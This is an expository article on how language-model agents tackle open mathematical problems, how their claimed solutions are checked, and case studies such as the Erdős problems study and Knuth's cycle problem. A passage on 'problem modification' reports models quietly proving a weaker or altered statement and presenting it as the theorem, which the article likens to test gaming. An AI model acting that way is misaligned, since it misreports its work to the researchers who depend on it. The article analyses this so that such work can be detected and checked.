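# Language models on open research problems: how they find solutions, how they fail and how to check their work

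## What it means to solve an open problem, and why checking is the hard part

A language model is a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build one by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the program predicts the next word well across a very large body of writing, then training it further on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Researchers mostly run a model as an agent, which works in many steps: it writes a program, runs it, reads the output and chooses what to try next. The agent runs inside a harness, which is ordinary software that splits up the work, calls the model repeatedly and checks what it returns. A harness can run one agent for an hour or thousands of agents for days. The resulting answer is a candidate solution until someone checks it.

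An open problem is a question with no known published answer. Every science has them, but most of the strong evidence about language models comes from mathematics, where there are well-known lists of open problems and other people can check a finished argument line by line.

### What models had solved by December 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The same day, five mathematicians posted a shorter version of the proof that they had checked themselves (Kallel and El Louadi, *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, 2026). In September OpenAI proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up": a smooth flow can break down in finite time. This is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers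 $1 million each. The run took about 10,000 agents and 88 hours (陳, *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半*, 2026). In October the company released hundreds more results and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for 167 years. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the primes are distributed among the whole numbers. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) notes that this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*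 (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

Three of the Clay problems, including P versus NP, remain open, along with half of a fourth. Still, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls current systems superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems, and this record makes that hard to dispute. It is less clear how original the solutions are. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, wrote in *About FrontierMath* in July that even the most impressive results came from known techniques. The Riemann proof may have made that judgment out of date, but mathematicians have not yet worked out what its ideas are.

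### No answer key

Before 2026, the most publicized results came from examinations. In 2025, models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out that this settled little about research, because Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers. A marker can check an Olympiad script against an answer key, but an open problem has no key, so the judge has to decide whether a proposed solution is correct by examining the solution itself.

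Failure is also harder to judge on an open problem than on an exam. A model that finds no answer may have missed one, or the problem may have no answer in the form requested. When Epoch AI assembled a set of unsolved problems for testing models, it aimed for ones that the contributing mathematician thought were at least 80% likely to be solvable as stated, but the mathematicians often had little confidence in their estimates.

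Some open problems have a partial substitute for an answer key, because finding an answer can be far harder than recognizing one. One problem in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetry, known as the group M23. No known technique finds one, including very large computer searches, but a short program can quickly check whether a given polynomial qualifies. Most mathematics lacks this property and is written as papers in ordinary prose, which someone has to read.

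### Four questions for any claimed solution

Judging a claimed solution means asking whether it is correct, whether it answers the intended problem, whether it is new, and whether it matters. Kallel and El Louadi make similar distinctions but combine novelty and importance. The two are worth separating because a literature search can settle whether a result is new, but only people in the field can judge whether it matters.

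Correctness in mathematics means that every step follows from the ones before it. In experimental science it means that the data exist, the researcher obtained them as described, and they support the conclusion.

The Navier-Stokes result shows that a correct answer can still be disputed on the second question. In OpenAI's September proof, the fluid blows up under an external force designed for that purpose. The Clay Institute said the problem appeared to have been solved. Critics replied that a made-to-order force exploits a loophole in the problem's wording, though they did not allege an error in the proof. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University later announced a proof for the case without any force.

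Some problems listed as open have already been answered in work that nobody had connected to them, and a model trained on much of the literature may reproduce such an answer. The solution is then a rediscovery, correct but not new. Epoch AI also warns of a milder version, in which an existing result already provided most of the solution but the mathematicians who tried the problem did not know about it.

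A solution can pass all of these and still be of little interest. The problems in Epoch AI's set range from "moderately interesting", such as one construction in graph theory, to "breakthrough", such as a method for deciding whether a single crossing change can untie a given knot. A count of solved problems therefore combines results of very different importance.

The Riemann proof passes the four questions, but nobody can yet explain it, which raises the question of whether understanding should be a fifth. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must give people insight, so this one is not a proof. The mathematician Terence Tao, in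 *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), treats solving and verifying as the first two of five stages, followed by clear explanation, acceptance by other mathematicians and a place in the standard theory. Tao's account fits the facts better. Hundreds of theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and that premise is now proved whether or not anyone understands why it holds. But a mathematician who hoped to reuse the method on another problem has so far gained very little.

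### The kinds of check

The easiest check, where it applies, is to run a scorer, a program that automatically decides whether a candidate passes or how good it is. For a concrete object like the M23 polynomial, this can settle whether the answer is correct. It usually can't settle a claim about infinitely many cases, because a program can try a proposed construction on many large numbers, but this gives only good evidence, not proof. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), on AI-assisted work in information theory, likewise treats simulations and plots as support for a theorem that still needs a full check by experts or by formal proof. A scorer can also have a bug, or test for something slightly different from what its author intended.

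A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the method as breaking an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one mechanically. This is the strongest check of correctness available, but it covers only the statement as written in code. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement and would also accept a disproof of it, but that disproof would not apply to the actual theorem.

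A model reviewer is a language model asked to judge whether a candidate is correct. It can read ordinary prose, which a scorer cannot, and it costs little to run. Nature reports that such models miss many errors and flag some that do not exist, so their verdict alone does not establish whether a candidate is correct. They are more useful for filtering candidates before people read them. The system in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses one step to propose errors and a separate step to test whether each one is real, with the aim of rejecting more bad solutions while losing few good ones.

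Expert review is the only check on this list that can address all four questions, but it is slow, and experts sometimes make mistakes. Several teams spent years checking Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the one Clay problem solved without AI.

Repeating an experiment serves some of the same purpose in laboratory science as checking a proof does in mathematics. If a second team gets the same effect with its own materials, the first result is much less likely to be due to chance, a slip or fabrication. But both teams may share a mistaken assumption, and repeating the experiment doesn't show whether the effect was already known.

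### Why judging costs more than producing

In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, Tao says AI has done to the cost of ideas what the internet did to the cost of communication. He says people can now generate thousands of theories for one scientific problem, and someone has to verify them all. The verification burden is the expert time and money needed to establish whether candidate solutions are correct, relevant and new.

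The length of a model's output is a poor guide to how much work it takes to check. A model can write a derivation or a literature review in moments, but checking it may mean reading the original sources, consulting a specialist or running an experiment. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) observes that even a brief reply can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate. The checker has to do this work even when the output turns out to be fine. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) notes that an author structures an argument once, but each person who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it.

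Wrong answers from a model also tend to be harder to spot than wrong answers from a person. After the first round of First Proof, a test of models on unpublished research problems, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American, in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, that the models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" along with real solutions. The wrong proofs cited published results as stronger than they are, or had the fatal mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, said no human who knew the vocabulary would make errors of this kind. Referees learn where to look from human mistakes, so their instincts are less useful here. Tao describes dozens of AI-written proofs on a website of Erdős's problems, many of them probably right. Experts have not volunteered to vouch for a substantial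 number of them, and some of the people who submitted them say they are not qualified to do so themselves.

Machines are taking over part of the work of checking proofs. Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013 that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. It grew to more than 500 pages, and a formal check came only in November 2026, after AI systems had become good at translating prose proofs into code. Kallel and El Louadi argue that such progress shifts the work without reducing it. As AI pushes the cost of generating a machine-checked claim toward zero, the same budget produces more claims, but experts have no more hours to judge whether each claim means what it should. In a set of ten results that OpenAI published in August, they measured 379 times as much proof code as statement code. People needed to read only the statements, but these introduced 218 definitions, each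 of which had to be compared with the standard meaning.

They also claim that no machine can ever take over this last judgment. To compare a formal statement with an informal question, a program would first need a formal version of the question, and someone would have to vouch for that translation. The logic seems sound, but it shows only that a human must vouch at some point, not for every result. Experts had vetted the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before Alpöge's proof existed, so checking that the statement matched the original question took almost no new work. People have the most left to check when a problem needs concepts that nobody has yet put into code, and in the laboratory sciences, where no proof assistant can help.

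### Capability and reliability

Capability is the best a system can do, and reliability is how often its output can be trusted. The results of 2026 are evidence of capability. Tao describes the record they come from as severely biased, because companies announce their successes but not their failures or how many attempts they made.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between how often models can answer a question correctly at least once and how often they do so every time. They used questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 544 prompts in families of four close variants and tested 18 models on them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and 100% when one success in several tries was enough. Their average fell to 86% when a model had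 to be right on every try at every variant. For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap was 80 percentage points.

These figures overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had answered wrong. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers also came from reading images, which matters little for a proof. The distinction between the two scores still applies to proofs.

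A research run can succeed even if the model rarely solves the problem, provided the check on its answers is good enough. Suppose a model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, each independent of the others. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. On average, 4 candidates will be right and 196 wrong. Now suppose the check accepts every right candidate and 5% of the wrong ones. It will accept about 14 candidates, about 10 of them wrong, so its precision (the share of accepted candidates that are correct) is 29%. To reach 90% precision, the check could accept no more than about one in 440 wrong candidates.

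## Stating the problem so that an answer means something

Even a check that never accepts a wrong proof will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, and models often produce such proofs. When Google DeepMind ran an agent on 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős, 63 of its answers were mathematically correct, but 50 of those did not answer the question Erdős had meant to ask. Usually the written problem allowed a reading that nobody intended. In other cases a model starts from a sound statement and proves a different one.

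### The study of 700 Erdős problems

In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website that collects the questions Erdős posed in his papers. By early 2026 it listed 1,179, with 41% marked as solved. "Open" on this site means roughly that at least one mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and found none.

From December 2 to 9, 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 problems that the site then marked as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) explains that they wanted a count that included the failures. Aletheia writes solutions in ordinary prose and has a built-in model reviewer. The team had too few experts to read 700 answers, so the reviewer filtered them first and passed 212 as potentially correct. Mathematicians,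 most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, then sorted these quickly, and the team accepted some misjudgments in return for speed. By December 21, 27 candidates were left. Specialists examined these closely and consulted outside experts when a solution was correct but might not be new.

The team could grade 200 of the 212 answers. Of these, 137 (68.5%) had fundamental flaws and 63 (31.5%) were technically correct, but only 13 (6.5%) solved the intended problem. The other 12 answers were ambiguous, some because the question was too open-ended for anyone to say what would settle it.

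The 137 flawed answers came from a late-2025 model, and current systems would probably do better. There is less reason to expect improvement on the 50 answers that missed the intended question, because if a problem statement has an unintended easy reading, a stronger model is at least as likely to find it.

Feng and colleagues sorted the 13 good answers into four classes. For two problems, numbers 652 and 1051 on Bloom's site, Aletheia produced the first known solution to the whole question. For two more, 654 and 1040, it produced the first known solution to one part. For another four, it rediscovered a solution that was already in the literature, independently as far as its logs showed. For the last five, it identified a published solution that the site had missed. So four results seem to be new. The team's experts thought that none of them would make a research paper on its own and that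 some were at the level of student exercises.

Even grading for correctness required some judgment. Four of five mathematicians accepted Aletheia's first answer to problem 1051, but the fifth thought one step was too loose, as it appealed to unnamed "standard comparison theorems". They still disagreed after discussing it, so the team used the output of another run.

The team spent longest on finding out whether a solution was already in print and whether it answered the question Erdős had meant. Checking the mathematics took less time. A grader needs only the proof and its references for that, but finding out what Erdős meant can require reading several papers, written years apart, in which he worded the same problem differently. A proof assistant would not have helped the team find earlier solutions or work out what Erdős meant. As the team and outside experts looked further, the number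 of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four.

### How the wording went wrong

Most of the misreadings came from terms with more than one accepted meaning. Bloom's site has conventions for such terms, but the team had not given them to Aletheia.

"Convolution" was one of the terms that caused trouble. A convolution combines two functions f and g on the positive whole numbers into a third, whose value at n is a sum of products f(a)g(b). Additive convolution sums over the pairs with a + b = n, and Dirichlet convolution sums over the pairs with ab = n. If f and g both equal 1 everywhere, the additive convolution at n = 101 is 100, because there are 100 ways to write 101 as an ordered sum of two positive whole numbers. The Dirichlet convolution is 2, because 101 is prime and the only products are 1 × 101 and 101 × 1. A question about how fast a convolution grows can therefore be hard under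 one meaning and trivial under the other.

The term "completeness" caused similar confusion. In common usage, a sequence of whole numbers is complete if every large enough number is a sum of distinct terms, and strongly complete if this remains true after deleting any finite number of terms. The powers of 2 are complete, but deleting 1 leaves only even sums, so they are not strongly complete.

Other statements had lost a condition. Problem 654 concerns n points in the plane, no four of them on a circle, and asks whether some point must have nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia's answer was no. Its counterexample puts half the points on the horizontal axis and half on the vertical axis, in mirror-image pairs. A point on either axis is equally far from both members of each pair on the other axis, so no point has more than about three quarters of n different distances. This answers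 the question as stated on Bloom's site. But in two earlier papers Erdős had asked a weaker version with the condition that no three points lie on a line, which the counterexample violates because all its points lie on two lines. Aletheia's output mentioned this condition and gave an answer for that case too, but it was wrong. The team therefore counted the problem as only partly solved.

### Erdős-75, a flaw in the original

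Erdős himself made the mistake in Erdős-75. The problem is about graphs, which are sets of points (called vertices) with some pairs joined by edges. The chromatic number of a graph is the fewest colors needed to color its vertices so that joined vertices have different colors. A set of vertices is independent if no two of them are joined. The problem is to find a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, in which every small piece is easy to color. More exactly, for every ε > 0, any n vertices of the graph must contain an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) vertices, once n is large enough.

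Aletheia derived a solution from a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem provides graphs with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which any piece that needs many colors must be extremely large. Aletheia chose how large to make these pieces and obtained a graph in which any n vertices need at most log log n + 3 colors, with logarithms to base 2. The most common color among those n vertices therefore covers at least n/(log log n + 3) of them. Vertices of the same color are never joined, so they form an independent set, and for large n this set has more than n^(1−ε) vertices. The argument is correct, and the problem was not trivial.

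Bloom's site had copied the question accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but Erdős had omitted the condition that the graph itself have only ℵ₁ vertices. He had stated the question correctly in two other papers. Feng and colleagues learned of the omission only when they consulted outside experts.

The limit on size matters because very large graphs give much more freedom. A second DeepMind model solved a harder version of the problem, also without the limit, in which any n vertices must contain an independent set whose size is at least a fixed fraction of n. Its graph has 2^ℵ₁ vertices, which is more than ℵ₁. Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi (1982) had already shown essentially the same thing without the limit. They proved that there are graphs of arbitrarily large chromatic number in which, for any n vertices, two colors are enough for nearly all of them. The larger color class is then an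 independent set containing nearly half of the n vertices.

Sometimes people have to reconstruct the right wording of a problem. In January 2026 a model solved problem 728 more or less on its own, after some feedback on a first attempt. Tao described the solution as "in the spirit of the problem", as reconstructed by the website's community. A reconstruction is more convincing if people write it down before they see an answer, since afterwards it is tempting to prefer the reading that fits the answer.

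### Conjectures drawn at random from new papers

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, give some reason to think that conjectures in current papers may have no fewer gaps than old questions of Erdős. They collected conjectures from mathematics preprints, most of them posted since February 2026, and used models to remove those that did not seem to be open, which left 1,924. They then sampled 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures would not dominate.

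Each conjecture went to up to three different OpenAI models, one after another. The first model received the full paper. Later ones received the conjecture, some extracted context and the earlier attempts. Each model had to return a proof, a counterexample or a verdict of "unresolved", and only unresolved conjectures went on to the next model.

| Pass | Model | Conjectures tried | Proofs proposed | Counterexamples proposed |
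|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 33 | 49 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 11 | 15 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 11 | 6 |

The models proposed resolutions for 125 of the 200 conjectures, with 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples. A new instance of the model that produced each resolution reviewed it, and 84% passed. No expert checked the resolutions, and a model may miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, so Jenne and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a rate of solved problems.

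Some of the counterexamples were suspiciously simple. One was the trivial group, which has a single element. Another was a graph with one vertex, which the model labeled a "literal counterexample". Several answers had a paragraph headed "Scope" that listed changes to the conjecture under which the counterexample would fail. The researchers suspect that the conjectures' authors meant at least some of these changed versions. They also had a model assess whether the authors might have implicitly excluded each case, and it rated this very plausible for a significant portion of the counterexamples from the first two passes. These ratings are only guesses about what the authors intended, so the true share is uncertain. Such a counterexample still helps the author repair the statement, but the intended conjecture remains open.

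The prompts had told the models to interpret each conjecture in the spirit its authors intended, and the first model had the whole paper to work from, so neither precaution is enough. Jenne and colleagues also used a model to extract the definitions and assumptions that each conjecture depends on. They revised the instructions and tried stronger models, but a model reviewer still often found the extracted context insufficient. Some assumptions appear only in a paper's introduction, and authors leave others out because everyone in the subfield knows them.

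### When the model changes the problem

Even when a problem is stated precisely, a model may prove something else. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem modification and lists it among seven recurring failures observed when coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were given research-level proofs to work on. A model might alter a quantifier (a phrase such as "for every" or "there exists"), strengthen an assumption, weaken the conclusion, or prove a special case and present it as the theorem. Its proof of the changed statement can still be correct in every line.

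Goldbach's conjecture, for example, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Each change below makes it easy to prove.

| Change | Altered statement | Why it is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Different quantifier | Infinitely many even numbers are sums of two primes | Add 3 to any odd prime |
| Added assumption | Every even number that is twice a prime is a sum of two primes | Add the prime to itself |
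| Weaker conclusion | Every even number above 2 is a sum of two or more primes | Add enough 2s |
| Restricted range | Every even number from 4 to 1,000 is a sum of two primes | A computer can try them all |
| Substituted object | Every even number above 2 is a sum of two odd numbers | Add 1 to the odd number just below it |

The same changes are harder to see in a long technical proof. Erdős-75 requires one graph that works for every ε. Building a suitable graph separately for each ε proves a weaker statement with almost the same wording. Problem 1040 is a real case of a missing assumption. For the second of its two parts, Aletheia cited a published theorem as if it settled the question, but the theorem holds only under additional conditions.

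A proof can also openly solve an easier, related problem instead of the intended one. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof, for example, addresses the version with an external force, which Liu (2026) writes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that people expected to be much easier. Because OpenAI disclosed the force, mathematicians could judge the result for what it was. Readers can't do that when the substitution is unannounced and deep inside a proof.

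An and colleagues compare problem modification to test gaming, because the output looks like a valid proof to the checker without doing the task. They show that this failure occurs but do not report how often.

Proofs tend to go wrong by adding assumptions that make the result easier to prove, so a reader should check whether the solution uses conditions that the problem doesn't state. For a counterexample, the reader should check whether the problem left out an intended condition, since that makes a counterexample easier to find.

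### A procedure for the statement

If a problem appears in several papers, whoever sets it should first compare all the versions, since the missing conditions in Erdős-75 and problem 654 were both in print elsewhere. They should then define in writing every term that has more than one meaning, even where specialists would find the definition unnecessary. Liu advises against abuse of notation, the shortcuts mathematicians use when they trust the reader to fill in the details. Liu also recommends writing "prove or disprove" whenever the statement might be false, so that the wording does not bias the model toward one answer.

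The statement should then say what would count as trivial and exclude degenerate objects, such as the empty set, the one-vertex graph or the trivial group, unless they are meant to be allowed. It should also say what form an answer must take, and it should number the parts of a question so that a solution to one part cannot pass as a solution to all of them.

With the extra condition restored, problem 654 might read as follows:

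> Take n distinct points in the plane, with no three on a line and no four on a circle. Prove or disprove: for every ε > 0 there is a number N such that, whenever n ≥ N, at least one of the points has at least (1 − ε)n different distances to the others. A counterexample must satisfy both conditions and must work for arbitrarily large n.

It is worth testing the statement on the smallest cases before the main run. If a graph with one vertex refutes a conjecture, the conjecture almost certainly lacks a condition. A model can do part of this work if asked for the simplest object that satisfies or breaks the statement as written. In the study by Jenne and colleagues, the median first attempt cost about a dollar, far less than a long run on a faulty problem. Small cases cannot expose every flaw. The missing condition in Erdős-75 concerns uncountable graphs, so no small example would have revealed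 it. Catching a flaw like that requires a specialist to read the statement, ideally before the run. Pharos, one of the agent systems Liu describes, prompts the user to review the problem statement before research begins.

After the run, someone should compare the original statement, word by word, with what the solution actually proves. In QED, a separate agent does this before any checking of the proof's logic, and any discrepancy counts as a failure. People can do the same by keeping the original in a file that the agent cannot edit and comparing its assumptions, order of quantifiers, range of cases and conclusion with those of the final theorem. They also need to read the proof, because the final theorem may match the original while the argument proves less. Phrases such as "we may assume" and "for sufficiently large n" are worth checking. Treating every discrepancy as a failure will occasionally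 reject a solution that proves more than the problem asked, but a person can easily reinstate it. Aletheia's solution to Erdős-75 would have passed this comparison, because it matched the written statement exactly.

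## Searching by repeated trial and error

Once the problem statement is fixed, a model usually works in a loop. It proposes a candidate answer, tests it, and then revises it or tries something else. The test may be a program that checks a construction, or a model that looks for gaps in a proof.

*Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) goes through one such search using the notes that Claude kept. Early in 2026 Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, was writing about cycles in graphs for a future volume of *The Art of Computer Programming* and had been stuck on one problem for several weeks. His friend Filip Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released three weeks before. About an hour later Claude had a construction for half of the cases.

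### Knuth's problem

For a whole number m, a graph has m³ vertices, each labelled with three coordinates ijk that run from 0 to m − 1. Three arrows lead out of every vertex, and each raises a different coordinate by 1, with m − 1 wrapping around to 0. The task is to divide all the arrows into three sets so that each set forms a single cycle that visits every vertex once. Knuth had a solution for m = 3 and wanted a general one for all m above 2. Stappers had found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16, so a general one probably existed.

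The three cycles must leave each vertex by different arcs, so there are six ways to assign a vertex's three arcs to the cycles. For m = 3 there are 27 vertices, which gives 6²⁷ possible assignments, or about 10²¹. A computer that tried a billion per second would need about 32,000 years to try them all. Even a complete list of the solutions for m = 3 would not provide a rule for larger m.

### The 31 explorations

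Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's exact words and told it to write up each exploration before starting the next. He had to repeat that instruction many times, and some results were lost when the session crashed.

Claude first tested linear and quadratic formulas in the coordinates for the choice at each vertex, but none worked. A direct search for m = 3 was too slow. Claude then built one cycle in a snaking pattern through all the vertices, and tried but failed to split the remaining arcs into two more cycles.

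The first real progress came at exploration 15, when Claude sorted the vertices into layers. A vertex's layer is s = (i + j + k) mod m, the remainder after dividing the sum of its coordinates by m. Every arc raises s by 1 (mod m), so every path goes through the layers in order and returns to its starting layer after m steps. This makes the problem much smaller, because a path that visits all m² vertices of one layer before it repeats must visit all m³ vertices of the graph. By exploration 18, a search organized by layers could find a solution for m = 3 in a tenth of a second.

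In exploration 20, Claude used simulated annealing, a method that makes small random changes to a candidate and keeps the ones that help. Early on, it also keeps some that hurt, to avoid getting stuck. Claude found a solution for m = 4 this way, and by exploration 24 it had reported solutions for 6 and 8. The solutions had no visible pattern in common. After exploration 25, Claude concluded in its notes that annealing "cannot give a general construction. Need pure math."

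Exploration 27 was a near miss. Claude rotated the coordinates of the snaking cycle to get two more cycles. For every m from 3 to 9, each of the three cycles visited every vertex, and they conflicted over arcs at only 3(m − 1) vertices. For m = 9, that is 24 of 729 vertices, so a scorer that counted conflicts would have rated the candidate at 97%. But the candidate did not lead to a solution, and Claude ruled out the whole approach in exploration 29.

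Claude then went back to the annealing solution from exploration 20 and found that within each layer the choice depended on only one coordinate. In exploration 31, Claude turned this into a short Python program, which gave correct answers for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

### The rule for the first cycle

The program's rule for the first of the three cycles fits in a small table.

| Layer | Condition | Coordinate to raise |
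|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | j = m − 1 | i |
| s = 0 | any other j | k |
| 0 < s < m − 1 | i = m − 1 | k |
| 0 < s < m − 1 | any other i | j |
| s = m − 1 | i = 0 | k |
| s = m − 1 | any other i | j |

For m = 3, starting from the vertex 022, it gives these steps:

| Vertex | s | Coordinate raised | Next vertex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 022 | 1 | j | 002 |
| 002 | 2 | k | 000 |
| 000 | 0 | k | 001 |
| 001 | 1 | j | 011 |
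| 011 | 2 | k | 012 |
| 012 | 0 | k | 010 |
| 010 | 1 | j | 020 |
| 020 | 2 | k | 021 |
| 021 | 0 | i | 121 |

The nine vertices in the left column are all the vertices with i = 0. The cycle then covers the nine with i = 1 and the nine with i = 2, and returns to 022.

Knuth's proof works the same way for any odd m. The first coordinate, i, changes only in layer 0, and only when j = m − 1, so it keeps the same value for many steps. While i = 0, k increases by 2 (mod m) each time the cycle returns to layer 0. In the trace, k is 0, then 2, then 1. If m is odd, steps of 2 eventually reach every value of k, so the cycle visits every vertex with i = 0 before i changes. If m is even, they reach only half of the values. With m = 4, the rule leads from 000 back to 000 after 8 steps and misses the other 56 vertices. Similar arguments cover the other values of i and the other two cycles.

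Claude found the construction and tried it on five values of m. Stappers ran the program successfully for every odd m from 3 to 101. Knuth proved that it works for all odd m, and Kim Morrison, a member of the Lean community, soon had a machine-checked version of the proof. Claude did not supply a proof, but its program already worked for any odd m, using the rule that Knuth later proved correct. A commenter in a Hacker News thread on *Claude's Cycles* therefore gave Claude too little credit in objecting that it had only produced examples, which Knuth then generalized.

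### Why passing small cases is not a proof

Knuth also counted how often a pattern that works for m = 3 also works for larger m. For m = 3, there are 11,502 cycles that visit every vertex. Each one gives a rule for larger m if 0 stays 0, 2 becomes m − 1, and 1 stands for any value in between.

| Values of m for which the rule must work | Rules that pass |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11,502 |
| 3 and 5 | 1,012 |
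| 3, 5 and 7 | 996 |
| Every odd m from 3 up | 996 |

About 91% of the rules that work for m = 3 fail for m = 5. One of them produces a cycle of 75 vertices instead of 125. Another 16 rules work for both 3 and 5 but fail for 7. There are no failures after that, so testing up to m = 7 would have been enough to pick out the good rules. But only a proof can show that none of the remaining rules fails at m = 9 or m = 10,001.

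Stappers's 50 successful tests were good evidence for Claude's rule, partly because most of them used values of m that Claude had not used to find it. They justified looking for a proof.

### The even case

Claude did much worse when m was even. Stappers asked it to continue after the odd case, but it got stuck and eventually could no longer write working test programs. In a second attempt of about four hours, Claude made some progress but spent the last part mostly speeding up its search rather than looking for the construction it needed.

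Another of Knuth's friends, Ho Boon Suan, then used OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex to obtain a program that worked for every even m from 8 to 200 and for some larger values up to 2,000. Within days, GPT-5.4 Pro had written a 14-page proof, *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude’s Cycles* (2026), that the program is correct for all even m of at least 8. Stappers's earlier solutions cover 4 and 6. The main text of the latest revision of Knuth's note, dated March 16, still describes the even case as open, but the postscripts report that it is settled.

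Sanghyun Park of Yonsei University gave a separate proof for every m ≥ 3, odd and even, and formalized the construction in Lean (*Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus*, 2026). By September, Park had extended the result from three coordinates to any number from two up (*Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori*, 2026).

### How much more attempts help

The simplest way to search harder is to try more often. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

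1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of success and 300 give 95%.

Real attempts are not independent. They come from the same model and usually the same prompt, so they tend to start with the same ideas and get stuck in the same places. The average success rate can then be very misleading. Suppose a model has a 10% chance per attempt on a tenth of the problems and no chance on the rest, so that its average success rate is 1%. A hundred attempts at each problem would solve nearly all of that tenth, or about 10% of all problems, whereas the formula applied to the average predicts 63%.

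An and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Pro two research problems in probability, with five separate attempts at each. All ten attempts left out essential steps. Five failures on a problem are only weak evidence that the model can't solve it, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail five times in a row in 24% of cases. QED, their own system, had already solved both problems using the same family of models, so the models could do the mathematics when the search was structured differently.

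One remedy is to make the attempts less alike, for example by using different models or by telling the model to avoid an approach that has failed. Two people who followed up on Knuth's problem had GPT and Claude models work on it together. The other remedy is to give up independence and let each attempt use the results of earlier ones. Claude's exploration 31 depended on a solution from exploration 20, so the formula does not apply to that session.

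### Evolutionary program search

Evolutionary program search automates this kind of learning. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in *Nature* in January 2024, used it to find new constructions in combinatorics. DeepMind followed it with AlphaEvolve in 2025. Open-source versions include OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve.

These systems search for a program, which may itself be the answer or may generate it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out the steps in AlphaEvolve:

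1. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and a scorer.
2. The system picks some programs from its archive and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model writes a modified program.
4. The scorer runs the new program and rates it.
5. If the program is correct and ranks high enough, the system adds it to the archive, and the loop returns to step 2.

An archive that kept only the highest-scoring programs would soon fill with near copies of one program. AlphaEvolve can avoid this by evolving several separate populations, known as islands, or by keeping the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout, so the system improves only through the programs stored in the archive.

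The method suits problems whose answer is a complicated object that can be checked exactly. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies it to grids of zeros and ones. The aim is to fit in as many ones as possible while avoiding a forbidden pattern, which is a fixed number of rows and columns that meet only in ones. A program can check a grid for the pattern and count the ones, and each grid that passes gives a lower bound on the maximum.

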